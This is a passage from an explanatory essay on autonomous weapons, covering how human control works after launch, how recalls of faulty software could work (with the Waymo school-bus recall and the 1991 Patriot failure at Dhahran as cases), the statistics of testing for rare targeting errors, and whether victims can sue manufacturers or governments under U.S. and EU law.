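Even if no civilians were left in that part of the front, an order to attack everything cannot spare medics or wounded or surrendering soldiers, whom the law also protects. It would also have endangered any Ukrainian soldiers who had strayed into the area. By Wood's standard, the people who sent the drones could still have been in control of them, much like someone firing blindly into the air. Control in this sense would help a court decide whom to blame without protecting the wounded in the search area.

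A court would also need evidence. Small Wars Journal notes that weapons without a data link may leave no operator logs or video. The drones that inspected the site could show what the attack had hit, but not whether one of the soldiers had been trying to surrender.

### What can change after launch

Devitt considers a child who is killed after walking into a building that someone has already fired at. People have traditionally treated such a death as terrible but not immoral if whoever fired did their best with what they knew. This view suits a shell better than a weapon that searches for two hours, because a longer search makes it easier to predict that something will change. But autonomy could also help, since a weapon that could detect the child and abort would be better than one that could not.

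Losing contact may be a reason to stop. Devitt gives the example of a drone that normally confirms a target with its own camera, a human operator and outside intelligence. If the enemy jams its communications, the camera alone may not be enough, and the drone may have to withdraw. Withdrawing is the safe choice, but it gives the enemy what they wanted from the jamming. A commander who wants the drone to continue should be able to show that its sensors are good enough to confirm the target on their own.

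Proportionality is especially hard to settle in advance, because the expected civilian harm and the military advantage can both change. Destroying a tank that controls a bridge may justify some risk to a nearby house at 1 a.m. By 2 a.m. a family may have taken shelter in the house, or the enemy may have given up the bridge. The commander in the invented mission avoided this problem by banning attacks near buildings, though the ban would let some lawful targets escape. Deciding early is most convincing when the expected civilian harm is so close to zero that no one has to judge how much is acceptable.

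Limits can also loosen without outsiders noticing. Small Wars Journal warns that a software update could greatly expand what a weapon does just a week after an army acquires it, and that troops may adopt new practices before anyone formally approves them. In the valley, moving the shutdown time from 3 to 5 a.m. would double the risk to tractor drivers without changing how the drone looks.

Technical locks might help. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes hardware that would end an autonomous device's authority at preset limits when the device is offline. But if the army that owns the weapon also controls the lock, outsiders would still have to trust the army or inspect its records.

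### Attention instead of loops

Some critics think terms like "human in the loop" distract from what the human actually does. Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that the framework is "a nonsensical argument" because operators are almost always under pressure to defer to the speed and authority of AI.

Holland Michel (2026) makes a similar complaint about the phrase "meaningful human control" in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*. Some people take it to mean a hand on the trigger, while others may include an engineer who wrote part of the targeting code years earlier. He also objects that people can have the means to intervene, such as a kill switch, without any continuing duty to use them. He prefers "mindful" control, in which the user is conscious, undistracted and aware of their own biases. For example, a weapon's interface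 could make the user check other sources for nearby civilians before approving an attack.

This standard rightly rules out approving 300 targets an hour without thinking. Its implications for the valley mission are less clear. The planners were attentive when they wrote the directive, but nobody was paying attention to the valley at 2 a.m., so Holland Michel would probably not be satisfied. His standard is also hard to apply to missile defence, since he writes that a mindful act is impossible to rush. An investigator can find out how long an operator spent on a target and which sources they opened, but would find it much harder to establish whether the operator was thinking about the target.

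### Incoming missiles, the open sea and a town

The case for deciding early is strongest against incoming missiles. The ship's crew could die while waiting for approval, and few civilian objects fly just above the sea towards a warship at 300 metres per second. The case is weaker if the target profile also covers aircraft, as the losses of Flight 655 and the Tornado suggest. A crew could let the system fire at missiles automatically but decide for themselves whether to fire at anything that might have people on board.

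On the open sea, whether a human can decide before launch depends on the target and the communications link. Radio travels poorly through seawater, so an operator may be unable to confirm each attack by an underwater weapon, and tight limits on area and target can exclude most civilians. Heller points to precedents such as CAPTOR, an American naval mine that releases a torpedo when it detects a submarine. Schwarz and Renic reply that CAPTOR is not comparable to AI weapons that identify targets from a much broader set of parameters. CAPTOR is a reasonable precedent for a weapon that attacks only submarines, but a weak one for a weapon that has to distinguish warships from fishing boats and merchant ships. A surface warship at 30 knots takes about 11 minutes to travel ten kilometres, so if the link works, a person usually has time to check the target.

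The case for confirmation is strongest in a town, where no boundary on a map will exclude civilians and many attacks require someone to weigh the harm to people nearby. If jamming prevents confirmation, the army may have to wait or send soldiers, and soldiers could die as a result. Heller's best reply is that a frightened soldier may shoot too early, whereas a machine can wait for clearer evidence because it doesn't have to protect its own life. That is a good reason to let a machine hold its fire without asking anyone, but the army could still require it to get permission before shooting.

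## Could a weapon that kills the wrong people be recalled?

Some weapons will kill the wrong people no matter how carefully humans decide on attacks. A recall is meant to stop the same fault from killing again. An army can withdraw or repair a faulty weapon, as armed forces already do with aircraft, but in the United States no outside regulator could order it to, because recall law leaves out almost every weapon. Recall works best on a fault that engineers can identify and that every unit shares. It is much harder to apply to software that learned to recognise targets from examples and misidentifies a small share of targets.

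### How a civilian recall works

Under Title 49 of the U.S. Code, a car recall can begin with the manufacturer or with the government. A manufacturer that learns of a defect, and decides in good faith that it affects safety, must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). An old letter from NHTSA gives the deadline as five working days. NHTSA can also investigate on its own initiative. It must let the manufacturer argue that the car is safe, but it can order a recall if that argument fails.

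The manufacturer must then send owners a notice that clearly describes the defect, assesses the danger, and explains how and when to get a free repair. If too few owners respond, the regulator can order a second notice. The manufacturer also reports on the recall campaign every quarter for two years and once a year for three more, so the regulator can track repairs.

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) runs a similar system for household products. Companies must report a possible serious hazard within 24 hours of obtaining information about it, according to the CPSC's *Duty To Report Questions*. Whether a defect counts as a substantial hazard depends on its pattern, the number of units sold and the severity of the risk, under the U.S. Code's section on *Substantial product hazards*.

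A product can be dangerous without being defective. In Compliance Magazine's *CPSC Gets Aggressive about Failure to Report* quotes the Consumer Product Safety Commission's handbook, which gives the example of a kitchen knife. A knife has to be sharp, so its sharpness is not always a defect even though people cut themselves, but a handle that tends to break may be one. By the same reasoning, the defect in a missile would have to lie in whom it kills, not in the fact that it kills. Under the handbook, a product can also be defective when the company made it exactly as intended, which would matter for targeting software that runs as designed but selects the wrong targets.

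### Which weapons the law covers

Consumer-product law does not cover military drones, because Title 15 of the U.S. Code excludes anything that companies do not customarily sell to consumers. It also excludes civilian firearms and ammunition. The Consumer Product Safety Commission can therefore order a recall of a dangerous gun safe but not of a pistol that fires when someone drops it, although gun makers sometimes recall guns voluntarily.

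Representative Debbie Dingell's bill, the *Defective Firearms Protection Act* (2026), would remove the exclusion for firearms. It would keep the exclusion for non-consumer goods, so the commission still could not recall an army's drones.

Army trucks are an odd exception. When AM General recalled some trucks it had built for the Army in 1986, NHTSA told it that the recall law did not apply, but the agency later reversed its position. Its chief counsel, Erika Jones (1988), explained in *FMVSS Interpretation* that the only legal test is whether a vehicle is made primarily for public roads, and these trucks spent 60% of their working lives on them. AM General had objected that a recall law was pointless when the government was the only customer and could enforce its contract. Jones was not sure that the contract let the government demand a repair once it had accepted a truck, but under the recall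 law the Defense Department could petition NHTSA to find a defect.

Missiles and armed drones fail this test because nobody makes them primarily for public roads. If an army mounted an autonomous gun on one of those trucks, NHTSA could probably act on faulty brakes but not on faulty targeting software.

### Fixing every copy at once

Recall appeals to engineers because it can correct one mistake in every copy of a machine, which no army can do with its soldiers. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes an example. In August 2025, the company released software that changed how its robotaxis predicted the behaviour of other road users. Some of them then stopped for a school bus but drove on while its red lights were still flashing, because the software wrongly determined that they were blocking the bus.

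The first known case was on 22 September. Engineers traced the cause in October, and the company updated all 3,067 cars between 5 and 17 November, finishing eight weeks after that case. By then the police had issued 12 citations, but no car had hit anyone while passing a bus in this way.

Human drivers also pass school buses illegally, and a software update can't correct them. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes a bus picking up children in Austin, Texas, in January 2026. Six vehicles passed it illegally, and only one of them was a Waymo.

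But that Waymo already had the new software. It stopped correctly and prompted a remote worker in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past. Asking a human turned a correct decision into a wrong one. A software update could change when the car requests help, but it would not make the worker look more carefully.

The repair may not have been good enough either. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether it had worked, because most of the incidents the agency had identified came after Waymo said the update was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.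 The inquiry does not show that the fix failed, and some of the later incidents may have had other causes, such as the remote worker's mistake.

Shared software also spreads faults as efficiently as repairs. Waymo's cars had not behaved this way before the August release. If an army sent a bad update to 3,000 drones just before an offensive, they could all start making the same mistake at once, whereas 3,000 soldiers would make different mistakes.

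### What armed forces have instead

Armed forces have their own ways to keep a bad weapon out of use or repair it, and some apply before the weapon is used. Article 36 of a 1977 treaty on the law of armed conflict requires its members to check whether a new weapon would be lawful. The United States never joined that treaty, but its Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review whenever one of the services acquires or modifies an autonomous weapon. In *Spotlight Panel on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Kate Conroy (2024), who proposed the advance control directive under the surname Devitt, considers stronger weapon reviews the easiest improvement. A legal review can stop an unlawful weapon from entering service, but it is unlikely to reveal an error that appears once in a thousand missions.

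The Department of Defense directive covers much of the repair part of a recall. Before troops can use an autonomous weapon, tests must show that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. The directive also requires monitoring for changes in the weapon's surroundings, data and use that could make it fail. After a software change, the service that owns the weapon must check that critical safety features still work, and the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation can order further trials.

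The directive also defines failure more broadly than product law defines a defect. A failure can come from bad code, human error, jamming, decoys or an unforeseen situation on the battlefield. This is useful because investigators would not have to prove that the software was to blame before acting.

However, the directive does not set out a procedure for withdrawing a weapon already in service, or specify how many wrongful attacks should start an inquiry. It adopts the principle that the military should be able to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways, but this principle does not require the military to do so.

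Safety messages and groundings fill part of this gap. The Army commands that manage equipment can warn every unit about a hazard, or tell units to stop using a model until mechanics have inspected it. In December 2023, after a crash off Japan killed eight airmen, Naval Air Systems Command grounded every version of the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. It lifted the order three months later. The United States could do without its Ospreys for those months, but an army that depended on one type of drone in the middle of a battle might not be able to ground it.

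| Measure | Who can order it | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Legal review | Head of the military service's department, with Pentagon lawyers | Keep an unlawful weapon out of service |
| New tests after a software change | The service that owns the weapon; the director of operational test and evaluation | Show whether the change broke something |
| Safety message | The command that manages the equipment | Warn units, restrict use or halt it |
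| Grounding a fleet | The same command, the service's leaders or the defence secretary | Stop all use of a model |
| Stopping use locally | The commander in the field | Protect people in one area |

Everyone in the table ultimately answers to the defence secretary, who relies on weapons to win wars, whereas the regulator in a car recall doesn't make the cars or depend on them.

### The Patriot at Dhahran

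On 25 February 1991, near the end of the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, killing 28 soldiers and wounding 98. A Patriot battery was defending the area but never fired, because its computer was searching for the missile in the wrong part of the sky. Unlike in the friendly-fire incidents of 2003, the Patriot failed to attack something it should have attacked, but the case is still a good test of recall because engineers had already found the fault and written the repair.

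GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), by Congress's audit agency, explains what went wrong. When the radar detected a possible Scud, the computer used the missile's speed and the time to predict where it would appear next. It then searched only that area, called the range gate. The computer counted time in tenths of a second and converted the count into seconds for the prediction. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals, and the computer's registers held only 24 binary digits, so it lost about 0.0000000954 seconds for every tenth of a second it counted.

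At ten ticks a second, 100 hours is 3.6 million ticks:

3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.343 seconds

A third of a second matters a lot when the target is a ballistic missile. GAO's figures show how the error grew:

| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift in the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

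The distances imply a missile speed of about 2,000 metres per second. At the 3,750 miles per hour that GAO gives elsewhere for a Scud, the shift after 100 hours would be about 575 metres, still well outside the gate.

The Army office in charge of the Patriot had known about the problem for two weeks. On 11 February it received Israeli data showing that the gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. The Patriot could not track a Scud once the shift reached 50%, which at the same rate would take 20 hours. Officials did not work this out at the time. They assumed that nobody ran the system that long, because its designers had expected crews to move it every few hours. The battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours.

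The office released corrected software on 16 February. On 21 February it warned users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, but did not say how long was too long. The software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991), an Associated Press story based on Army documents, says the software arrived in Saudi Arabia on 24 February but the battery had not installed it by the time of the attack. Both dates could be right if the tape carrying the software took two days to get from its point of entry to Dhahran.

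The crew could have managed without the new software by restarting the computer, which took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero. Restarting it every eight hours would have put the battery out of action about 0.3% of the time.

A car maker's recall notice must describe the defect, assess the danger and tell owners what to do. The 21 February message was far too vague to meet that standard. According to the Army's documents, technicians had ranked the problem below other improvements they were making. *Machine Failing* attributes this to the distance between the soldiers who used the Patriot and the contractors who wrote its software, since the contractors did not know how the soldiers were running it.

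The Army's investigators thought the clock error was the most likely reason the battery failed to fire, but that nobody would ever know for certain. Better records might have settled the question, but American commanders had not used their portable data recorders because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. The Israelis had found the clock error using their own recorders.

### What counts as a defect in software that learns?

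The Patriot's clock error was unusually easy to diagnose. It was the same in every battery, it grew at a steady rate, and anyone with the design documents could check it with a calculator. By contrast, engineers train a modern target-recognition model on many examples of tanks and other things. Training adjusts millions of numbers inside the model until it can usually tell them apart. When the model mistakes a tractor for a tank, there may be no faulty line of code to find.

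Every model that identifies targets makes some errors, so one error does not prove a defect. The error rate also depends on where the army uses the model. Suppose a model misidentifies 0.1% of vehicles in open country and 5% in farmland, and that 1% of its test scenes were farmland. Its overall error rate in testing would be about 0.15%. If the army then moved to a region that was half farmland, the rate would rise to about 2.6%, roughly 17 times as high, with no change to the software. The manufacturer could fairly argue that the model had met its specification and that the army had used it in the wrong place.

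An enemy can also raise the error rate on purpose. If its soldiers learn that a drone ignores vehicles shaped like tractors, they may disguise their tanks as tractors. The army might respond by making the drone less cautious. That would endanger farmers as much as a manufacturing defect would, though it would be strange to call it one.

Retraining may not fix the error permanently. Engineers can add thousands of pictures of tractors and get the model to recognise them, but it may then become worse at recognising ambulances. A later update meant to improve something else could also bring the tractor error back. Waymo's trouble with buses began with an update to a different function.

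A more workable definition would treat a defect as an error rate above an agreed limit in stated conditions. The limit might be one tractor in 1,000 mistaken for a tank, in farmland, by day. Directive 3000.09 already makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. A weapon that failed to meet one of these in the field could be recalled. Investigators would not have to explain the error before acting, but they would have to measure how often it occurs.

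Recall based on error rates would still miss some terrible cases, because the machine can cause harm without making an error. Conroy argues that people meticulously planned some of the most shocking AI-enabled harms to civilians in recent wars, and that the AI "did exactly as asked".

### Three thousand clean tests

Rare errors are hard to measure. Suppose a weapon classifies 3,000 vehicles in realistic trials without a single mistake. If its true error rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)^3,000. The highest rate that would still produce one at least 5% of the time comes from this equation:

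(1 − p)^3,000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / 3,000 = 1 in 1,000

After 3,000 trials without an error, testers can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about one in 1,000. At that rate, a fleet that examined 20,000 civilian vehicles in a month could misidentify 20 of them. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000, testers would need about 300,000 trials without an error.

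The trials must also resemble conditions in the war and be independent of one another. 3,000 pictures of the same 40 tractors are much closer to 40 trials than to 3,000. Simulation can supply many trials cheaply, but it can only include the kinds of farmland, weather and enemy tricks that somebody thought of.

A repair has to pass the same sort of test. If the old error rate was one in 1,000 and engineers believe they have halved it, they need about 6,000 trials without an error to be 95% confident that they have. Strictly, the count starts again with each new version of the model. An army that updates its drones every week may never finish testing one version before it sends out the next. In June 2026, Senator Gallego's office asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if a rewrite of Directive 3000.09 compressed testing.

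### How many deaths before anyone notices?

Testing cannot rule out rare errors, so a recall would often depend on reports from the war. These reports are likely to be incomplete, because the weapon's users may not see whom it killed and may record a dead farmer as a fighter.

Suppose officials recognise one wrongful killing in five and open an inquiry after five recognised cases. The inquiry would then open after about 25 wrongful killings on average, though by chance the number could easily be 15 or 35. If the weapon wrongly kills one person a week, 25 killings would take nearly six months. If the inquiry and repair then took eight weeks, the weapon would wrongly kill eight more people unless someone grounded it in the meantime.

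Two changes would reduce this toll. If officials opened an inquiry after the first recognised case, about five people would have died. If they kept the threshold at five cases but recognised four in every five killings, about six would have died. Lowering the threshold is cheaper, but it would produce more false alarms. Better recognition requires people to visit the sites of attacks, speak to witnesses and compare what they learn with the weapon's records. The Pentagon scientist who would recall a robot only if it repeatedly killed the wrong people assumed that someone would count those killings.

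### What a working scheme would need

A recall would first require a record of each attack, including what the sensors detected, which software version was running, what limits the commander had set and why the weapon fired. The record-keeping rule in the Senate committee's draft defence bill of June 2026 would provide part of this, if it survived the negotiations. A drone that explodes on its target destroys its own memory. It could send a short record just before impact unless the enemy is jamming it, so some attacks would leave only a record of the settings at launch.

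The people who build the weapon also need to know what happens to it in use. In 2003, a company that made trucks for the Army complained to NHTSA that the Army's feedback was "purposely vague" and prevented any meaningful review. The company also worried that reporting problems with its trucks to the regulator could help an enemy. NHTSA excused it from the early-warning reports that car makers file, though on the grounds that the trucks had no civilian counterparts.

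The company's worry about secrecy is reasonable, and it applies more strongly to weapons than to trucks. An enemy who learned from a public notice that a drone cannot recognise tanks parked beside barns could park its tanks there. That is a reason not to publish the details, but an army could still send a classified notice to every unit with the drone and to allies who had bought it. The Army was vague with its own Patriot crews, though secrecy did not require it to be. An army could also publish the number of inquiries and recalls without describing the faults.

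Incident reports should include near misses, as they would in the Senate committee's proposed repository. The repository would be much more useful if it also accepted reports from outside the armed forces, because a hospital or a victim's family will often know before the army does that a dead man was a farmer. In his letter, Gallego asked the Pentagon which staff it had assigned to civilian harm from autonomous weapons, and whether its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had anyone dedicated to the subject.

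Someone other than the weapon's users and makers should investigate. The NTSB is a possible model. It finds causes and recommends changes but leaves recalls to the regulator. Waymo and the Austin school district are both formal parties to the NTSB's school-bus investigation. A military version could give investigators security clearances and access to the software, and let a representative of the people harmed submit evidence. It would not work as well in enemy territory, where investigators may have to rely on satellite images and telephone interviews. An army might also fear that frank answers would lead to prosecutions. Because of the same fear, aviation investigators have long had to separate finding causes from assigning blame.

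The power to ground a weapon during a war is the hardest to arrange. Even a company that faces no enemy can resist a request to stop. In late 2025 the Austin school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children travelled to and from school, and an NHTSA official, Tanya Topka (2025), asked in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether the company had done so. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo refused to suspend service because it considered its software fix sufficient. A general whose troops depend on drones has a much better reason to refuse. Six Patriot batteries protected Dhahran's airfields and ports, and grounding all of them would have left the area undefended against Scuds. Even installing new software meant shutting a battery down for an hour or two.

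The army could restrict the weapon instead of withdrawing it. If a drone mistakes tractors for tanks, the army could ban it from farmland and keep using it in the desert. The restriction could take effect automatically after a credible report, and a senior civilian could lift it only by giving written reasons. An emergency waiver, like the one in Directive 3000.09, would allow some flexibility, but it could become routine unless someone outside the Pentagon reviewed how often officials used it.

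An order to stop must reach every copy, including drones in crates without a radio link. Hardware locks like those Blycha and colleagues proposed might help. A drone could refuse to arm itself if nobody had renewed its software approval in the past 30 days. But a unit cut off from its headquarters might find all its drones locked when it needed them most, or an enemy might learn to trigger the locks.

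An army could also require a person to approve each of a suspect weapon's attacks until engineers have repaired it. That would keep the drone in use and give someone with another source of information a chance to spot the tractor. If jamming makes approval impossible, the army has to either let the drone attack without approval despite its known fault or stop using it.

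## Can victims sue the manufacturer or the government?

A recall doesn't compensate the families of people the weapon killed. Treating the weapon as a defective product could also mean making the manufacturer pay them. In the United States, a foreign civilian hurt in combat has almost no chance of winning a lawsuit against the government and a slim chance against the manufacturer, though the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026) slightly improved the chance against the manufacturer. European law looks more generous as written, but its newest version has only just taken effect.

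### Three kinds of defect

Suppose an army sends out a drone to destroy tanks, and the drone kills a farmer on a tractor. To sue the manufacturer, the farmer's family would normally have to show that the drone was defective. Product liability law recognises three kinds of defect.

A manufacturing defect makes one unit differ from its design, as when a drone leaves the factory with a cracked lens or a corrupted copy of its software. American courts usually apply strict liability to such defects, so the manufacturer must pay even if nobody was careless. But a drone that mistakes a tractor for a tank is probably working as designed, with the same software as all the others.

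A design defect is present in every unit. Many American courts ask whether the manufacturer could have reduced a foreseeable danger by choosing a reasonable alternative design. The family could argue that the company should have trained the software on more pictures of tractors, added a second camera, or programmed the drone not to fire when the target's identification was less certain.

A product has a warning defect if its manufacturer did not tell users about a danger they could have avoided. If the company knew that its software confused tractors with tanks and told no one, the family might have a claim. But a warning would have gone to the army, not the farmer, so it could have saved him only if a commander had read it and kept the drone away from farmland. If the company did warn the army, that may protect it from liability even though the warning did not save the farmer.

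Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015), an early study of who would answer for autonomous weapons, predicted that complex software would make a manufacturing flaw hard to prove, that no comparable weapon would exist to serve as an alternative design, and that warnings would be of little use because the danger was obvious in general but unpredictable in detail. The point about alternatives is weaker now that armies have several generations of armed drones. If the army handed over the recording, an expert could run a rival company's software on it to see whether that software recognised the tractor.

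### A product that is meant to kill

Some courts also ask whether a product is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. This test fits weapons badly because the buyer is an army, which expects the drone to kill people, and the farmer neither bought nor used it.

Bystanders are not automatically barred from suing. A pedestrian, for example, can sue a car maker if defective brakes cause a crash. But drivers and pedestrians both want the brakes to work, while an army and a farmer near the front line may want different things from the same drone.

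For example, a drone that fires when it is 90% confident might destroy 80 of every 100 tanks it sees and attack four of every 100 tractors. If engineers raised the threshold to 99%, it might destroy 50 tanks and attack one tractor. The army could call the drone with the 99% threshold defective because 30 more tanks escape and may kill its soldiers. Farmers could call the drone with the 90% threshold defective because it attacks three more tractors. A jury comparing the two designs would have to decide whether destroying 30 more tanks justifies risking the lives of three more tractor drivers, and judges are very reluctant to let juries decide that.

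### The contractor defence

That reluctance helps explain the main protection for American weapon makers, which comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988). David Boyle, a Marine helicopter copilot, survived a crash off Virginia in 1983 but drowned because he could not get out. His father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the water pressure. A jury awarded him $725,000, but an appeals court overturned the award. By five votes to four, the Supreme Court recognised a defence for military contractors and sent the case back for the appeals court to clarify how it had applied that defence.

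Under this defence, a company does not have to pay for a design defect in military equipment if it meets three conditions:

1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The company warned the government about any dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

The defence rests on the Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue the government over many kinds of careless accident but keeps the government immune from suits over officials' policy choices. The majority reasoned that the design of military equipment is such a choice, and that suing the company would challenge it indirectly. It wanted the same principle to apply when civilians sue, for example over the noise of fighter jets.

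Under the ruling, a manufacturer can still be liable for leaving a safety feature out of an air conditioner if the government specified only how much it must cool. The defence also does not generally protect the manufacturer of a stock helicopter that an official orders by model number. Victims may therefore be able to sue the manufacturer of a drone that an army bought off the shelf.

It is unclear how the first condition applies to software that learns. A contract requiring a drone to recognise 95% of tanks is much like the order for the air conditioner, because it specifies a result and leaves the method to the company. But officials do not have to approve everything. Mondaq's *The Ninth Circuit Upholds Dismissal of Marine Helicopter Crash Suit* describes a case about an Osprey aircraft in which the court accepted the defence even though officials had approved a system's detailed design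 but not the effects of a particular kind of sand on it. A drone maker could argue that the Pentagon had approved its recognition model and did not need to approve how it classifies tractors. The family could reply that nobody can meaningfully approve millions of learned numbers.

The third condition covers only dangers the company knows about. If a company tests its drone on farmland and finds the tractor problem, it must report the problem or lose the defence, but it has nothing to report if it never runs the test. Justice William Brennan complained in his *Boyle* dissent that the defence would protect a company even from liability for a blatant, easily fixed defect if the company had missed it and the government had approved the plans.

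Brennan also pointed out that Congress had repeatedly considered bills to protect contractors and passed none. According to *Boyle as Constitutional Preemption* (2025), many critics think the ruling is inconsistent with the views of its author, Justice Antonin Scalia, who generally disliked judge-made law.

### Flight 655 in court

The Federal Tort Claims Act also keeps the government immune from claims arising from the combatant activities of its forces in time of war. This exception defeated the claims of families of people who died on Iran Air Flight 655, which the USS Vincennes shot down in 1988. The families argued that the Navy had operated the ship carelessly and that the companies behind its Aegis combat system had designed the system badly.

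In an earlier suit, the families of four passengers had sued the government and 12 contractors, partly under strict liability. In *Nejad v. United States* (1989), the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California held that judges could not examine combat decisions because the Constitution leaves them to the president. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that courts could hear such cases and award damages, but the families still lost because of the combat exception. Although Congress had not declared war on Iran, the court found that a series of significant battles was enough to make it a time of war.

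The Ninth Circuit gave three reasons for the exception. Fear of lawsuits could make soldiers too cautious in battle. War creates so many innocent victims that it would make little sense to compensate only those harmed by carelessness. And few Americans would want to punish troops for harming people while trying to protect themselves.

The companies had no immunity of their own, but the court protected them too. It held that in wartime nobody owes a duty of reasonable care to the people against whom the military directs force, so it did not matter whether Aegis was defective. This protection is much broader than the contractor defence, because the companies did not have to show that they had followed specifications or warned anyone.

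This reasoning fits an autonomous weapon less well. The captain of the Vincennes chose to fire at that particular aircraft, whereas nobody chose the tractor as a target. The farmer's family could argue that the army directed force only at tanks and that a defect redirected it at the farmer. The manufacturer would point out that *Koohi* applies the exception even when American forces hit "an unintended target".

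In *Bentzlin v. Hughes Aircraft Co* (1993), the same California trial court extended the protection to a claim by American families. Relatives of six Marines argued that a manufacturing defect had made a Maverick missile swerve into the Marines' vehicle during the Gulf War. The judge dismissed the case before they could gather evidence, reasoning that lawsuits would slow the delivery of weapons and that a trial would expose secrets about a missile with no civilian equivalent. A claim over an ordinary army truck might have been treated differently, because the truck's design may already be public.

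### Abu Ghraib and the Foreign Claims Act

In *Saleh v. Titan Corporation* (2009), the D.C. Circuit extended the protection even further. Iraqis sued two companies whose employees had worked as interpreters and interrogators at Abu Ghraib, the prison where American soldiers abused detainees. The court dismissed their claims because the employees had been part of a military operation under military command. It said the aim of the combat exception was "the elimination of tort from the battlefield" (tort law lets injured people sue for damages). It was also concerned that lawsuits could bring soldiers into court and lead contractors and the military to blame each other.

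The court suggested that victims could instead seek compensation under the Foreign Claims Act, which lets the American military pay foreigners without a lawsuit, usually up to $100,000. One of the Iraqis, Haidar Saleh, received $5,000 under it, even though the Army's investigation indicated that nobody had abused or interrogated him.

The farmer's family would probably get nothing under the act, because it excludes harm that results directly or indirectly from American combat. It makes a narrow exception for accidents and malfunctions involving military aircraft, including their weapons, on the way to or from a combat mission. The family might therefore qualify if the drone had attacked the tractor while flying home, but probably not if it had attacked while searching for tanks.

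### What Hencely changed

In 2016, a Taliban operative working for a subcontractor of the American company Fluor built a bomb at Bagram, a US base in Afghanistan, and killed five people with it. Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old soldier who had tried to question him, suffered a fractured skull and brain injuries. The Army found that Fluor had failed to supervise the man as its contract required. Hencely sued the company, and an appeals court dismissed the case under a rule much like the one in *Saleh*.

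On 22 April 2026, the Supreme Court voted six to three in *Hencely* to revive the lawsuit. It held that combat does not automatically block claims against contractors. A contractor is protected only if its conduct can fairly count as the military's own, and the military had not told Fluor to leave the bomber unsupervised. The majority noted that American courts had heard claims for wartime damage since the early 1800s. In 2008, the Pentagon had warned contractors not to expect the government's immunity for their own actions.

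Justice Samuel Alito argued in dissent that trials like this would put military decisions before juries anyway. Fluor had said it would blame the Army for letting a former Taliban member onto the base, so lawyers might question commanders and demand sensitive documents. This serious objection would apply to many claims about autonomous weapons, because a drone maker's most natural defence is that the commander sent the drone to the wrong place.

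*Hencely* leaves the contractor defence in place for weapon makers but emphasises its limits. The ruling helps victims most when a company broke its contract, for example by delivering a drone that made more errors than the Pentagon allowed. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor Operating in a Combat* (2026) concludes that the appeals-court test from *Saleh* is no longer good law, but does not conclude the same about *Koohi*. A judge could decide that *Koohi* is still good law because it concerned people the Navy had fired at, or that it gives the kind of blanket protection the Supreme Court rejected.

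The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress could restore broad protection for contractors, as it has done for those that test atomic weapons, or narrow the protection further. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) reported that contractors were expected to reconsider their risks and prices.

### When the evidence is secret

A family can have a good case and still lose because of secrecy. The closest precedent for a lawsuit over an autonomous weapon is probably *White v. Raytheon Company* (2008), in the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts. A Patriot missile killed Navy pilot Nathan White in 2003, and his widow sued the missile's manufacturer on behalf of his estate and their three children. She argued that the company had known the system could mistake allied aircraft for missiles.

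Raytheon replied that the Army had known this too and had accepted it. The company also blamed the Army for the death, saying that another American surveillance system had been correctly tracking White's jet as friendly but the Army had not connected the Patriot to that system. The Patriot crew could also have ordered the missile to destroy itself at any point before impact.

The Army then claimed that the Patriot's design and the crew's rules for firing were state secrets. The judge accepted that White's family could make a basic case from public information, but found that Raytheon could not defend itself fairly without revealing secrets, so he dismissed the lawsuit. *Hencely* did not deal with this problem. The problem may be worse for autonomous weapons, because the most useful evidence would be the recognition software and its known mistakes, which an enemy would also want.

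### The new European directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers strictly liable, so an injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The injured person does not need to have bought or used the product. The directive counts software as a product, and a manufacturer can be liable for an update that causes harm or for failing to provide an update needed for safety.

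The directive applies to movable goods in general and does not exclude weapons. It does exclude certain nuclear accidents and free, open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, among other things. It has no express equivalent of the American contractor defence. A company can escape liability if the law required the defective feature, but what an army asks for in a contract probably doesn't count as a legal requirement.

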